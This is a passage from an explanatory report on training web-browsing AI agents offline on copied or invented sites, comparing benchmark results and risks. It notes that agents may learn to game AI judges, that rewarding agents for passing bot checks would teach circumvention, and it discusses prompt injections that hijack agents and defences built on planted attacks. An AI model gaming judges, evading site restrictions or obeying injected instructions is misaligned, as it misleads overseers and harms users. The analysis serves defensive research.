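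The result suggests that the basics of operating a screen carry over from one program to another. It doesn't show whether internet access would have helped, because Anthropic didn't report training the same model both ways. The 7.7% came from a different model, so some of the difference may reflect Claude's general ability. Anthropic credits the result partly to Claude's other skills. OSWorld also covers office programs and image editing, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean a model is good at using websites.

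Scores have risen a great deal since then. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it released the model in September 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. We can't tell from either score whether offline practice was enough, since the developers may have used many kinds of training.

### Offline training followed by live tests

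Two projects from 2026 come close to a controlled comparison of training on live and copied websites. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on live websites. They first showed it 412 successful demonstrations by a larger model, then had it practise about 2,200 tasks. *WebHarbor* started with the same demonstration-trained model but had it practise on copied websites, using the same training method, browser tools and kind of reward.

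The table shows the percentage of tasks each version completed. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 popular live sites, and Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on more than 100 live sites.

| Test | After demonstrations only | After practice on live sites | After practice on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live) | 60.2 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 47.0 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| WebArena, already signed in | 26.1 | 20.4 | 28.8 |
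| WebArena, agent must log in | 21.2 | 16.8 | 26.1 |
| *WebHarbor*'s own test, checked by software | 29.1 | 19.7 | 30.0 |

The WebVoyager result is the most impressive, because the agent had never practised on copies of those 15 sites. The lead on Online-Mind2Web could easily be chance, because bot checks blocked about 38% of the tasks and the remaining 186 or so are too few to establish a 3.4-point difference. The agent had also practised on copies of most of the sites in that test, though not on the same tasks.

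The live-site scores for the other agent come from its developers' own paper, published months earlier. Websites change, and *WebHarbor* found that 22% of WebVoyager's tasks were out of date, so the two agents may have faced slightly different tests.

The measured improvement also depends on how the answers are graded. During training, a language model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each final answer was correct. Language models also judged both live tests, where practice on copies added more than 20 points. Where software checked the results, practice on copies added between 0.9 and 4.9 points. On *WebHarbor*'s own test, the gain was 0.9 points by the software check but 6.0 according to an AI judge. The agent may have become better at convincing a judge as well as at browsing. This doubt also applies to the agent trained on live sites, so it weakens the claim that copies work as well as the live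 web less than it weakens the claim that either agent improved greatly.

*WebHarbor* describes its agent as trained entirely on copies, but the 412 demonstrations came from live websites. The result therefore supports practising offline after a little live experience, but doesn't show that an agent can learn without any live data.

One possible reason for the copies' advantage is that they fail less often. In both projects the model makes several attempts at each task, and training compares them with one another. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

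$A_i = \dfrac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$,

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that task. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that two attempts take the same sensible steps, but a bot check stops one of them. Unless the developer removes the blocked attempt, training rewards those steps in one case and penalises them in the other. Yang and colleagues built software to separate such failures from the model's own mistakes, but it may not catch them all. *WebHarbor* didn't test this explanation.

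Kar and colleagues found a similar transfer with a larger model, though they didn't train a version of it by reinforcement learning on live sites. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved from 56.9% to 70.6% on invented sites it hadn't seen and from 24.8% to 35.6% on average across three live tests, so most of the gain carried over to the real web. Some of the improvement came from training on 51,700 recorded examples before reinforcement learning began.

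The model mostly learned more from practicing on invented sites than on recordings. It scored 39.2% on Online-Mind2Web after practicing on invented sites and 35.3% after practicing on recordings, although it did slightly better on a shopping test after practicing on recordings. Interaction may matter more than exact likeness to a real site, but the researchers had also used Online-Mind2Web's tasks to decide which skills the invented sites should cover, which gave those sites an advantage on that test.

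Transfer can be very uneven. A model trained on *AutoWebWorld*'s invented sites completed 27.42% of WebVoyager's tasks, compared with 5.62% for a general model of similar size. It completed 60.47% of the tasks on the Cambridge Dictionary's site but only 7.32% of those on Google Flights. All these agents are far smaller than the models that OpenAI now trains offline. GPT-6 Astra already passes 86.7% of *WebHarbor*'s test when software checks the results, so a leading model would need harder practice than these copies provide.

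### What practice sites leave out

Real websites change without notice, but a recording shows a site only as it was on one day. *WebHarbor* replaces some live features, such as interactive maps and price tickers, with simpler versions. Developers can update or vary the copies, but each update takes work, and the agent will still encounter changes nobody predicted.

Logins are easier to practise offline because developers can create as many accounts as they need. Nearly a third of *WebHarbor*'s tasks require a login, while none of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks do and only one of WebVoyager's tasks explicitly asks for one. A copied login page still leaves out some real obstacles, such as a code sent to the user's phone or a bank that locks the account after an unusual visit.

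Bot checks are a problem for both live training and live testing. *DynaWeb* dropped WebVoyager tasks on sites that the researchers' computers couldn't reach, and *WebHarbor* excluded attempts that a check had stopped. Such exclusions make sense when comparing agents, but they raise the scores. On Online-Mind2Web, where 38% of tasks were blocked, counting those tasks as failures would lower a score of 70.4% to about 44%. Offline training avoids the checks, so the agent doesn't learn what to do when one appears. The right response is often to stop and ask the user, which a developer could teach with a simulated check. Rewarding an agent for getting past real checks would teach it to work around restrictions.

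Live access doesn't guarantee practice on unusual layouts either. Yang and colleagues removed little-known and unstable websites from their training tasks. Kar and colleagues found that their invented sites began to look alike unless they varied the subject and visual style, so they used 961 styles and 1,160 subjects, such as aviation and yoga studios. Their model's score on a test of less common web tasks rose from 21.8% to 33.5%.

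Actions on a copied site also have no consequences. An agent that has made thousands of bookings on a copy of Airbnb, all erased at the next reset, may treat the real Airbnb just as casually. Completing more tasks on the copy wouldn't reveal this habit. *WebHarbor* warns that good performance on its copies doesn't guarantee safe behaviour on live websites.

### Whether offline agents meet hostile pages unprepared

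An agent trained without the live web won't encounter the attacks that criminals are using at the time, so it might be easier to hijack once it is released. But developers can plant prompt injections in simulated pages, as Anthropic already does.

An agent practising on the live internet would meet only about 81 prompt injections in 10 million pages, by the previous section's estimate. A developer that planted an injection in 1% of 10 million simulated pages would give its agent 100,000 to practise on, and could choose how difficult they were.

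Encountering an injection also doesn't teach an agent to resist it. Yang and colleagues rewarded their agent for finishing the user's task in the right format, so an agent that obeyed a planted comment and then finished the task could still have earned the full reward. The developer usually can't see what else changed on a live website, but on a copy, software like *WebHarbor*'s can inspect the whole database and fail an agent that altered an unrelated record. Detecting stolen data would need a further check, such as a log of every address the agent tried to open.

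Training on planted attacks prepares an agent less well for new attacks, because developers can plant only the kinds they know about. Anthropic's November 2025 safeguards did well against the automated attacks of the time but poorly against attacks that red-teamers wrote later. An agent may also learn the wrong lesson from planted attacks. The detector in the AdaptiveVPI study, for example, came to treat most harmless pop-ups as hostile.

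Developers can learn about new attacks while keeping the agent offline during training. They can collect the attacks from released products or with an ordinary crawler and replay them offline. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they tested agents in a sandbox with injections from real browsing. New attacks will take time to reach the training data, but an agent trained on the live web has the same problem as soon as its training ends.

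A proper comparison would start with four copies of one model. Two would practise on live sites and two on offline ones, with the same tasks and number of attempts. One copy in each pair would also practise on pages with planted injections. The researchers could add these to live pages inside the agent's own browser, so that no other visitor saw them. Adaptive attackers would then try to hijack all four copies in tests that used invented accounts and live pages altered in the same way. The researchers would also have to count the tasks each copy completed on clean pages, since an agent that refused everything would look secure.

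Such an experiment would need about 2,300 independent attempts against each agent to distinguish reliably between attack success rates of 1% and 2%. It would also put two half-trained agents on real websites, which is the danger that OpenAI's policy is meant to avoid. The researchers would therefore have to restrict the agents to reading pages or to sites whose owners had agreed.

No published study appears to have compared how well agents trained offline and agents trained on the live internet resist injections. *WebHarbor* and *Weblica* compare how well agents complete tasks, while Anthropic's tests measure resistance to injections without comparing the two kinds of training. It is therefore untested whether offline training leaves an agent more vulnerable to attackers, or whether planted injections fully make up for any such weakness.
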